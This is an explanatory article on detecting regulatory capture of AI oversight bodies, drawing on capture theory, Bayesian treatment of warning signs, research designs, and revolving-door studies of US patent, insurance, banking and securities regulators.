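# Observable warning signs that an AI oversight body is losing independence

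## What does it mean for an AI oversight body to lose independence?

An AI oversight body tests, audits, sets standards for or regulates the companies that develop AI systems. It may be part of a government, a private organisation or a unit inside one of those companies. The public relies on these bodies because a developer's interest in releasing a product can conflict with other people's interest in its safety. A body loses independence when someone with a stake in its decisions gains the power to distort them. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied how this happens in banking, transport, broadcasting and other industries since the mid-twentieth century, and the vocabulary for describing it in AI comes largely from their work.

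### The bodies and what they depend on

The AI Security Institute, which the UK government set up in November 2023, was the first state-backed testing centre. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and examines advanced models before their developers release them. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers. It therefore depends on ministers for funding and on the companies it tests for access to their models.

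The European Union's AI Office is a regulator. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) contrasts it with the original British, American and Japanese institutes, none of which had regulatory powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission, of which it is a part, can fine them. The Office depends on the Commission for staff and budget.

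Apollo Research, a British firm that tests models for signs of deception, is a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that a developer allows to test its models or review its safety claims. Such an evaluator can report what it finds but cannot block a release, and it gets access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing regimes in nine industries and predicts that auditors chosen by the company they audit will tend to be lenient, because they want to be chosen again.

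Standards committees have less visible power. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee, JTC 21, that drafts technical standards to support the AI Act. Once the Commission has formally adopted such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The committee needs experts, many of whom work for companies that the standards will bind. Company safety boards are closest to the firms they check. In 2024, OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a model's release, and drew the committee's members from its own board.

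### What counts as capture

Accusations of capture are already common in AI policy. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law. The idea of capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the 1971 article that made his theory famous (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*).

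In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works primarily for the industry's benefit, rather than mainly to protect the public. Firms want subsidies, barriers against new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices from the state. He expected them to prefer barriers over subsidies, since a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

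Stigler also tested the theory on American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where more of the highways had good surfaces, and where railways hauled freight over longer distances, since trucks competed poorly on long hauls. For four-wheel trucks, these three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states. The pattern fits his theory, but his method has a weakness. He inferred a rule's purpose from its effects, so almost any rule that benefits someone could count as one that the beneficiary had obtained.

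Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly. Regulation is captured when the law or the way officials apply it repeatedly departs from the public interest to suit the companies it governs, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single bad decision therefore doesn't qualify, and anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. The hardest requirement to meet is that the industry intended the departure and acted to bring it about. Showing that the industry benefited from a decision is not enough, since officials may have blundered or drifted, or may have written a good rule that also suited the industry. Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are the more common error.

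The definition also applies to bodies that do not regulate. At a testing centre or a safety board, industry may steer a test plan, a published finding or the timing of a release. The definition is hard to use for early warning, though, because it includes intent, which is usually the last part that outsiders see.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the good that an overseer does but still leaves the public better off than with no oversight at all, and strong when the public would gain from abolishing or wholly replacing the overseer. In Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the same two scholars put this as simple arithmetic. Let B stand for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs, C for the loss that capture causes, and η for the minimum net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is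 weak while

B − K − C ≥ η

and strong once the left side falls below η. If benefits are 100, costs 60 and the minimum zero, capture can destroy 40 units of value before abolition becomes the better choice. It follows that the strength of capture depends on the worth of the body as well as on the amount of influence. A modest push can tip an overseer that was barely worth having, while a very useful one can absorb a great deal of pressure and still do good. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare.

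AI testing bodies with no powers of compulsion still warrant concern, because much of what they produce is reassurance, and false reassurance can be worse than none. The railway lawyer Richard Olney made this point from the industry's side in 1892, when he advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss rightly add that the letter is evidence of one lawyer's hopes, not of how the commission behaved.

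Stigler described firms that wanted more regulation, aimed at their rivals, but firms can also want less. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which organised firms make rules, or their enforcement, weaker than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. They believe this form is now more common than the one Stigler described. One reason may be that lighter rules benefit every firm in an industry, whereas an entry barrier helps some and hurts others. In AI, both forms could occur together. A large developer might support a licence that small competitors cannot afford while pressing for softer tests of its own models.

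US bank regulation is a contested case. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed two rules to exempt those banks from more state law. It received over 2,700 comment letters, and most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes this as one of a long series of decisions that favoured banks. He hesitates to call the series capture in the strict sense, because officials could plausibly have believed at the time that freeing banks from regulation would make credit cheaper.

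### How industry gets its way

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the routes to losing independence. A government testing centre finds that a new model gave effective help with a serious cyberattack in 3 of 50 trials. The centre's rules call for a second round of tests, but the director waives it and the developer releases the model on schedule.

The director may have been thinking of a job with the developer. Traditional theories of capture emphasise reward, and Kwak lists its usual forms: an agency depends on the firms for funds, legislators who receive the firms' support pressure the agency in return, and officials hope for better-paid work in the industry. Fear can have the same effect when a company threatens a lawsuit or a political campaign. If the developer held out the prospect of a job to soften the centre's decisions, and the decisions keep softening, this is capture in the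 full sense.

Or the director may have wanted nothing and believed what the company told her. Its engineers sent logs in which the three successes appeared to come from a fault in the test set-up, and withheld others in which the model did the same thing without the fault. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI oversight is prone to this because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than officials, and officials who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the firms with most at stake. Relying on industry information does not prove wrongdoing, however. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that in complex fields even a regulator devoted to the public interest may have to rely on industry in ways that industry can exploit, and that the public may still prefer this to a ban or to no regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune”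 Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 experts about what would count as capture in AI, likewise treats industry participation as an important part of policymaking.

In a third version, the director has all the logs and no job offer. But she trained with the company's head of safety, admires his research, and meets him at every conference, so she accepts his word that the result was a fluke. Kwak calls this cultural capture. People side more readily with those they regard as part of their own group (identity), look up to (status), or know and will meet again (relationships).

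Kwak supports each mechanism with experiments from outside regulation. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In a bargaining game, players received better offers if researchers had labelled them "stars" after a trivia quiz, though the label was effectively random. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues sat behind them and could watch, but only if they often shared shifts. His evidence on regulators themselves is mostly anecdotal. When staff of the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large bank in 2010, an executive mistook a man who worked for the bank's regulator for one of them, and the man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

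In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that data on officials' social ties are hard to find. He also accepts that cultural influence need not be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. They would require proof that firms deliberately cultivated the shared outlook for their own benefit and at the public's expense. A friendship that simply developed between two researchers would not qualify, though it could lead an official to waive a test just as deliberate cultivation could. Kwak expects such influence to matter most where questions are complex and the agency has little capacity to study them, a description that fits AI testing well.

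### Lenient decisions with other causes

Formal independence is the protection that law or a charter gives an overseer, such as fixed terms for its leaders and a budget of its own. De facto independence is how freely the overseer decides in practice. An overseer can have one without the other. The director in the example might have had a fixed term and a protected budget and still have waived the test for a friend. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of a ministry, so it has little formal independence from the government, but its researchers may still reach their technical findings without interference. The loss that matters is the loss of de facto independence, which outsiders mostly have to infer, while formal protections are easy to look up.

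Pressure can also come from the government. A minister who wants the developer to build a data centre in the country might order the director to skip the second round. This is political control, and it may or may not serve the industry. Moss and Carpenter report a study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer in which political appointees at the US mine safety agency measurably changed how it acted, beyond any influence of the mining companies. Christopher Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, the offshore oil regulator that many observers regard as a textbook case of capture. He found that voters and legislators had also pushed the agency towards industry by giving it aims that may have been incompatible.

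AI testing bodies face this pressure from more than one government. In September 2026, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Ties to government can also be open and ordinary. That same month, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would also serve as security advisor to the government's AI Taskforce. The same question of political direction arises in the United States, where the government has twice renamed its own testing centre, now called CAISSI.

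Some overseers are lenient because they lack the means to be strict. Perhaps only two people at the invented centre could run the second round, and both were busy with another model. Stein and colleagues distinguish independence from three other things an auditor needs, which are resources, competence and access. They estimate that public bodies may need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. According to Araujo and colleagues, the American institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million in 2024. But if developers lobbied for the small budget to avoid scrutiny, the staff shortage is itself a product of corrosive capture.

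Finally, the company may be right. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers took this as a favour to existing stations that wanted no new competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the record and found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure. Every major interest group, from listeners to the makers of radio sets, had wanted the same decision. The director of the testing centre could have been in a similar position, with complete logs, a fault in the test set-up that her own engineers had confirmed, and nothing new to learn from a second round.

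## How can we tell whether a warning sign predicts capture?

When a testing centre waives a second round of tests, outsiders cannot see the director's reasons. They can see only circumstances, such as a budget that depends on one company or a deputy who has just left to work for that company. Calling such a circumstance a warning sign of capture is a prediction. To test it, researchers need to know which overseers industry captured and how often the same circumstance occurs at overseers that stayed independent, and research on capture has long been weak on both.

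### What a claim of capture must show

In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2014) describes the standards of evidence in research on capture as "rather low". Several generations of researchers have found that agencies' decisions correlate with what the regulated industry wanted, he argues, but few have shown that the correlation amounts to capture.

Carpenter gives several explanations other than capture for decisions that favour industry. One is representation, in which officials respond to voters or legislators who want the same thing as the industry. Officials may also have sound reasons to give weight to other features of a firm. A testing centre that clears a large developer's models faster than a start-up's may be doing the developer a favour, or it may have learned over the years that the developer's test logs are reliable. Moss and Carpenter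 cite earlier research showing that large firms can gain an advantage even when nobody has captured the regulator. The public interest and the industry's interest may also coincide on the issue. Carpenter leaves the list open because a correlation may have other causes.

Scholars can be too quick to infer capture without considering other explanations, as a dispute over US limits on cotton dust shows. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had paid to comply with them. He presumed that the firms now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also survive because of inertia, broad public support, or American institutions that make any law hard to change.

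Carpenter and Moss turn their definition of capture into three steps for proving it. Anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, show that policy shifted away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and show that deliberate industry action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. For the testing centre, the public interest might be stated in its own rule that every serious result needs a second round. The shift might be a rise in waivers from one case in 20 to eight in 20 over three years. The third step would need evidence such as letters in which developers pressed for waivers before the rise.

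For the first step, Carpenter suggests in an essay in the online magazine ProMarket that researchers could define the public interest using statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This approach would suit the EU's AI Office, which enforces a detailed law, better than a testing centre whose duties no statute spells out. Carpenter and Moss think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator in Stigler's example, comes closest to a complete proof, but even there they find the evidence for the third step elusive.

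People also disagree about which agencies have been captured. Coglianese, in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, observes that what people see as capture depends on their definitions, values and assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, uses data on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that organisations are more likely to call the process captured when they fail to get their way. A researcher who sorted agencies by their reputation for capture might therefore end up recording who had complained.

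It is often more practical to test whether a warning sign predicts a narrower outcome, such as an inspector reporting fewer violations, than to test whether it predicts capture itself. If the sign predicts lenient decisions, that is some evidence for it, although leniency can have causes other than capture.

### Two familiar diagnoses

The Minerals Management Service, the US offshore oil regulator, looked like a clear case of capture. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. Government investigators had already reported that some of the agency's staff accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry. *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure*, an excerpt of a news story published by the Society of Environmental Journalists,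 reports that two weeks after the blowout the agency issued a rule on undersea pressure using wording from the industry's trade group, as it had done dozens of times before. A month after the spill began, the government broke up the agency.

Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster*, notes that after the Gulf oil spill most observers went straight to asking why the agency was captured and what to do about it, and gave less attention to how far industry had captured it or whether that explained the spill. The gifts scandal, for instance, centred on about 50 people who collected oil companies' taxes in the form of oil and gas. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports Carrigan's point that this revenue unit was separate from the safety regulators in function and location. Its staff worked mainly in Colorado, and most of the regulators worked near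 the Gulf. The regulators are not completely cleared, however, because Carpenter and Moss cite a May 2010 New York Times headline about fraternising at the agency's Louisiana office.

Figures support Carrigan's alternative explanation, pressure from voters and legislators. In *Reform in Real Time*, he counted the non-budget congressional hearings at which the agency's staff testified. Regulation was a substantial topic in 22 of 77 hearings between 1982 and 1995, but in only one of 41 between 1996 and 2009, and that one mainly concerned another agency's programme on land. In a 1990 Gallup poll, Americans put environmental protection ahead of economic growth by nearly four to one. By early 2010, growth led by 15 percentage points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that modern rigs generally didn't cause spills. He had some grounds for this, since offshore operations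 had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009, compared with more than 430,000 in the ten years before that.

None of this rules out capture. The oil companies also wanted more drilling, and they may have helped change the political mood. But the most lurid sign mostly involved people who did not regulate drilling, and the agency's leniency has another plausible cause.

The accusation that the Federal Radio Commission was captured came from theory rather than scandal. By 1927, more than 700 American stations were competing for 96 frequencies, according to Donovan, Moss and Campasano in *Regulating Radio in the Age of Broadcasting*. A wider band would have made room for more stations, so the commission's refusal to widen it looked like a favour to existing ones. In *Capturing History*, Moss and Decker (2014) warn that this kind of reasoning is circular. A historian who follows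 Stigler infers a policy's purpose from its effects. Seeing that existing stations gained, the historian concludes that they arranged the policy, then cites the case as evidence for Stigler's theory, even though that theory supplied the only proof of intent.

Moss and Decker searched the historical record and found no other proof, and Moss and Carpenter described the evidence for capture as "essentially zero". The other groups that supported the decision had their own reasons. A later article in ProMarket explains, for example, that radio manufacturers did not want stations to move to wavelengths that their sets could not pick up.

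The wider history is still disputed. The economist Thomas Hazlett, whose book the Hoover Institution has summarised, argues that the Commerce Department had worked out how to recognise stations' property rights in the early 1920s, before the commission existed. If he is right, the commission may have been unnecessary, but that would not show that broadcasters had improperly obtained the 1927 decision.

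### The problem of hindsight

Both diagnoses started from an outcome and worked backwards. After a disaster, people search the failed agency for suspicious facts, and in an organisation of 1,600 employees they will probably find some. People search less hard where nothing went wrong. Carrigan found that the New York Times and Washington Post together published 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May. If most technical regulators borrow text from trade groups, borrowed text at the one whose industry had a disaster is very weak evidence of capture.

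In hindsight, false alarms are also easy to overlook. The investigators' report on the gifts looks like a missed warning because the spill happened 19 months after it came out in September 2008. To learn whether gift scandals predict safety failures, a researcher would have to follow every agency that had such a scandal, including those with a good record afterwards, and compare them with agencies that had no gift scandal.

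Warning signs also differ in when they appear. A leading indicator is visible before decisions become lenient, while a lagging indicator appears only afterward. An overseer's fee dependence, the share of its income that comes from one company or industry, can be a leading indicator because it shows up in a budget before anyone makes a decision. A fall in fines is a lagging indicator because it may itself be the leniency. Some signs are harder to classify. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecoms commissioner who provided a pivotal vote for several industry-friendly decisions and left for a regulated company just over a year later. Even if the hope of such a job influenced the votes, news of the move came too late to warn anyone about them.

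A warning sign need not cause what it predicts. Suppose a new director discourages strict testing, several senior engineers resign, and lenient decisions follow. The resignations were a good warning, but paying the engineers to stay would not have made the director stricter.

### How much one sign is worth

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 oversight bodies, 10% are captured, and a certain sign appears in 60% of the captured bodies and 30% of the independent ones. The sign therefore appears in 60 captured bodies and 270 independent ones, so only about 18% of the bodies that show it are captured. Someone who sees the sign should raise their estimate that the body is captured from 10% to 18%, but if they declared every such body captured, they would be wrong more than four times out of five.

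The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears in captured bodies than in independent ones. Here it is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. It applies to odds rather than to percentages:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of capture are 1 to 9 before we see the sign and 2 to 9 afterwards, which is 2 chances in 11, or 18% again. If the sign is absent, the chance of capture falls from 10% to about 6%, because 40 captured and 630 independent bodies lack it.

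Other invented signs show how the ratio behaves when the starting probability is 10%:

| Share of captured bodies with the sign | Share of independent bodies with the sign | Likelihood ratio | Probability of capture once the sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 53% |

The sign in the top row is worthless as evidence of capture, even though it would appear in nearly every history of a captured agency. The sign in the bottom row is the strongest evidence of the four when it appears, but anyone who relied on it alone would miss nine out of ten captured bodies. Several modest signs can together make a strong case, provided that they do not all have the same cause.

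The starting probability of capture matters as much as the sign, and nobody knows what it is for AI oversight bodies. It also depends on whether weak capture counts. If half of all bodies were weakly captured, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the probability of weak capture from 50% to 67%. Two people who agree about a sign could therefore disagree about whether a body that shows it is captured, if only one of them counts weak capture.

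### Research designs, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether testing centres become lenient when developers start paying them fees. The available study designs differ mainly in how many other explanations they rule out.

The case history, in which a researcher reconstructs one centre's decisions from minutes, letters and interviews, is the weakest method. It can uncover intent, which statistics seldom do, and it can refute a claim, as Moss and Decker's work on radio did. But one centre's history can't show how often fees and leniency go together, and researchers tend to choose a case because something went wrong there.

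A before-and-after comparison measures how much a body's decisions changed once a warning sign appeared. Suppose a centre objected to 20% of models in the two years before it introduced fees and 10% in the two years after. Fees may have caused the drop, but the models may also have become safer, or a new minister may have demanded quicker reviews. Comparing the centre with a similar one that charged no fees helps separate these causes. If the second centre's rate fell from 20% to 12% over the same years, something other than fees probably caused eight of the ten percentage points, which leaves about two for the fees to explain.

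In a natural experiment, an outside event determines which overseers change, in a way that resembles chance. For example, a law might switch every centre with a budget below £20 million to industry fees. A researcher could then compare centres just below the threshold with those just above it, which should otherwise be similar. The comparison depends on how the threshold was set. If developers had lobbied to put particular centres below it, the two groups would differ from the start.

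A randomised trial removes that doubt, because the researcher assigns the fees by lottery. With enough centres, the two groups will on average match in everything else, including things nobody measured. Carpenter and Moss point out that research on rule-making and enforcement can rarely meet this standard. No government will assign its regulators' funding by lottery, although researchers in India did randomise how pollution auditors were chosen and paid.

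This ranking covers only evidence about causes. To estimate a likelihood ratio, a researcher also needs a fair sample of overseers, a record of the sign made before the outcome was known, and a measure of the outcome that does not depend on the sign. A trial with a few dozen auditors in one place may establish a cause beyond reasonable doubt without showing how often the sign accompanies leniency elsewhere.

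### What studies of AI have measured

Research on capture in AI has so far focused on finding candidate signs. The 17 policy experts whom Wei and co-authors interviewed in 2024 named channels of influence including agenda-setting, the capture of academic research and the management of information. Interviews are a sensible way to list possible signs, but they record experts' beliefs, which may come from the same famous cases everyone else knows. The study did not follow any overseer's decisions, so it cannot show which channels lead to lenient decisions.

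Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerated claims about technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the periods around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits. Two team members read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their differences and settled on 249 instances.

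The choice of articles strongly affected the count. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door (staff moving between overseers and industry) appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and that their results do not bear on whether the mechanisms affect regulatory outcomes. The data cannot test whether a sign predicts capture, because the researchers counted articles rather than oversight bodies and had no comparison group of independent ones. They also counted reports of lobbying whether or not the lobbying worked. The study is more useful as a list of what to look for, and the low initial agreement between readers suggests that some of the 27 mechanisms need sharper definitions before anyone can monitor them reliably.

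Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which firms gain control over decisions by burying regulators in technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) partly tested this suspected warning sign by examining 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. If firms were using comments in this way, they should have supplied more technical evidence than other groups. Instead, businesses cited less evidence than others in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

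Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. Their method may understate such capture because they removed reports attached to the comments, where a firm might put its bulkiest material. They also measured what regulators received but not what regulators then decided.

Other researchers have proposed measures that nobody has yet tested. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) suggests tracking whether outside auditors have the right to publish their findings, how much access regulators get and how large evaluation budgets are, and presents these as hypotheses and targets for measurement. Testing them on AI overseers will take time, because the oldest state-backed testing centre is only three years old and there are too few such bodies, with too short a record of decisions, to estimate how often any sign comes before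 leniency. For now, those estimates have to come from industries with longer histories, such as banking, pharmaceuticals and telecoms.

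## Does staff moving to and from industry make an overseer lenient?

The revolving door is very common, and it is one of the few suspected signs of capture that researchers have tested on large samples. In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) traced the careers of people who headed 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before taking the post, and 64% did so afterwards. At the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), every head in that period had done both. A sign this common is weak evidence by itself. A more useful test is whether officials who later join industry decide differently while in office, and whom they favour.

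### What a future job might do to an official

Suppose a tester at a government centre hopes to work for an AI developer in two years. She might go easy on the developer in exchange for a job, or at least avoid annoying people who might hire her. This is the oldest explanation for leniency, usually called quid pro quo, and it goes back to Stigler. If it is right, leniency should be greatest towards likely employers and in years when they are hiring.

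The economists Yeon-Koo Che and David Salant argued instead, in 1995, that the prospect of a job in industry can make staff tougher. If a developer hires for skill, an employee of the oversight body can show hers by finding faults that others have missed. Staff who later leave for industry should then be tougher than colleagues who stay.

An official who hopes to move to industry might also make the rules complicated. The economist Elise Brezis uses the term "bureaucratic capital" for the knowledge and contacts that officials build up in office and can sell afterwards. A tester who writes a 300-page protocol becomes more valuable to any company that has to pass it. Such oversight looks busy and strict, but it burdens the public with complexity it does not need.

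These accounts predict different effects from a law that restricts officials' later jobs. If officials were doing favours for future employers, they should become stricter, because the favours would no longer help them get a job. If they were being strict to show off their skill, they should become less strict. If nothing changes, the officials who leave for industry may simply differ from those who stay. An official who sympathises with industry may be lenient in office and later glad to work for a company, without seeing the job as a reward for leniency.

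### Favours for a particular employer

The most detailed evidence comes from the US patent office, whose examiners often leave to join law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that filed them. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

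Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's generosity towards a firm, y, as

y = θx + η + ε

where x is how much the examiner wants to work there, and η and ε together are what the examiner believes the firm deserves. Capture means that θ is greater than zero. The difficulty is that η may rise with x. An examiner may think highly of a firm's applications, approve more of them for that reason, and later apply for a job there.

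To get around this, they compared how each examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated each firm. In a made-up example, an examiner approves 80% of applications from her future employer and 60% of everyone else's, while her colleagues approve 65% and 60%. Her colleagues' five-point gap suggests that the firm's applications are better than average, which leaves 15 points of her 20-point gap unexplained. In the real data, the unexplained gap was about 8.5 points. Examiners could not have produced this gap by choosing easy applications, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality.

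Examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them but did not. Approval rates were about five percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer. The favouritism grew in years when firms were hiring heavily. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they tended to find work, but examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. Admiration for one firm's applications cannot easily explain all these findings. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21–27% fewer citations, which suggests that examiners approved weaker applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of these findings requires an explicit deal, because a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same results.

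Analysts at credit rating agencies face a similar temptation, although they work for private companies. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and some later work for the firms they rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark and found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before moving, but found no inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other firms. The effect was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

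Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, reached a more favourable conclusion about analysts who rated securitised debt, which is backed by pools of loans. Investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate as their chances of being hired rose. The prospect of a bank job seems to have improved their work in general, but made a small part of it worse. ProMarket reports that Kempf found departing analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities became less accurate in their last year at the rating agency Moody's.

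### Leniency towards a whole industry

Each US state has an insurance commissioner with wide discretion over when to examine an insurer's finances and what to demand afterwards. Sally McCarty, a former commissioner, has said that many of her colleagues treat the post as "an audition for a better-paying job". The trade publication InsuranceNewsNet, in *Switching Sides*, found that 24 of the 50 commissioners in office a decade earlier had gone straight from the post into the industry.

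Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, traced the careers of 271 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018, about 37% of whom later worked in insurance. Those who did held 9% fewer examinations a year than the rest. They were also 13.6% less likely to order an early examination, and they reacted less when an insurer's capital fell relative to the legal requirement. This suggests they were not just choosing their examinations better, since they would then have stepped in quickly when an insurer looked shaky. Their examinations were 7% less likely to force an insurer to correct its accounts, and the gap was larger for big insurers, which are the most likely employers. They did not make up for this with other penalties.

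These comparisons are between different people, so an industry-friendly temperament could explain both the leniency and the later job. Changes in the law are a better test. Tenekedjieva found 14 changes to post-employment rules in 12 states. When the rules became stricter, commissioners bound for industry held more examinations, and they demanded corrections more often in early examinations and in examinations of likely employers. A law would not change anyone's temperament, so the result suggests that incentives affect leniency. Still, 14 changes is a small number, and a state may tighten its rules after a scandal that has already made commissioners more careful.

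Senior US federal officials face a similar restriction, called a cooling-off period. For one year after leaving office, they may not contact their former agency on behalf of others. Officials count as senior once their basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) examined the pay records of 22 million federal employees. At 33 of 166 agencies, they found an unusual cluster of people paid just below the threshold. They estimate that about half the staff at those agencies would hold their pay down to avoid the restriction, giving up around $6,400 a year. The estimated share is 32% in another version of the paper. On either estimate, many officials value a future industry job while they are still in government, but that doesn't show that they do anything improper to get one.

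Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied enforcement lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets and whose staff were exempt from the restriction until 2014. They compared lawyers paid up to $5,000 above the threshold with those paid up to $5,000 below it. After the exemption ended, lawyers above the threshold became about 35 percentage points more likely than those below it to bring an enforcement action in a given year, relative to the earlier gap between the two groups. That increase is roughly equal to the average rate for the whole sample. The lawyers above the threshold also took on more contested cases and more allegations of fraud. If they became stricter because their chances of an outside job had worsened, the hope of such a job may previously have made them lenient.

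However, the result depends on few people. The paper gives the number of lawyers as 609 in its text and 581 in its table, and most of them were below the threshold. The share below it rose from 64% before the change to 94% afterwards. The few who remained above it may have been those with no plans to leave, and they may have been keener enforcers for other reasons.

### Officials who became tougher

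An earlier study, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), suggests the opposite. It followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The study measured how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal prosecutors also took up the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

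Lawyers who went to firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with a middling number of such cases, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had cases with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Some outcomes were weaker among lawyers who went to specialist firms and had worked in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff. DeHaan and colleagues acknowledge that the study only covers cases the SEC filed, so it would not include a lawyer who did a favour by dropping an investigation.

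Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online CVs of current and former US bank regulators. They reasoned that if banks reward leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should leave for banks when enforcement is strict. Counting only severe measures, such as orders to stop a practice and the withdrawal of deposit insurance, they found that more regulators left when and where these measures were common. This fits the idea that banks hire people for their knowledge of the rules. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that banks in trouble with regulators need more help from people who understand them, whether or not those people had been strict. Lucca and colleagues call the test "admittedly naïve to some extent" and say it cannot rule out distortions at a finer level.

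Duchin and Wang's results on agency heads look like the strongest evidence against the quid pro quo account. They classed heads as revolving-door regulators if they worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after the post. Agencies under such heads took 53% more enforcement actions a year than the same agencies under other heads, after adjustment for the year and the heads' backgrounds. These agencies were also 45–60% more likely to issue rules of above-median complexity, measured by length and counts of words such as "must" and "if". Duchin and Wang conclude that the heads were increasing the value of their knowledge or proving their competence.

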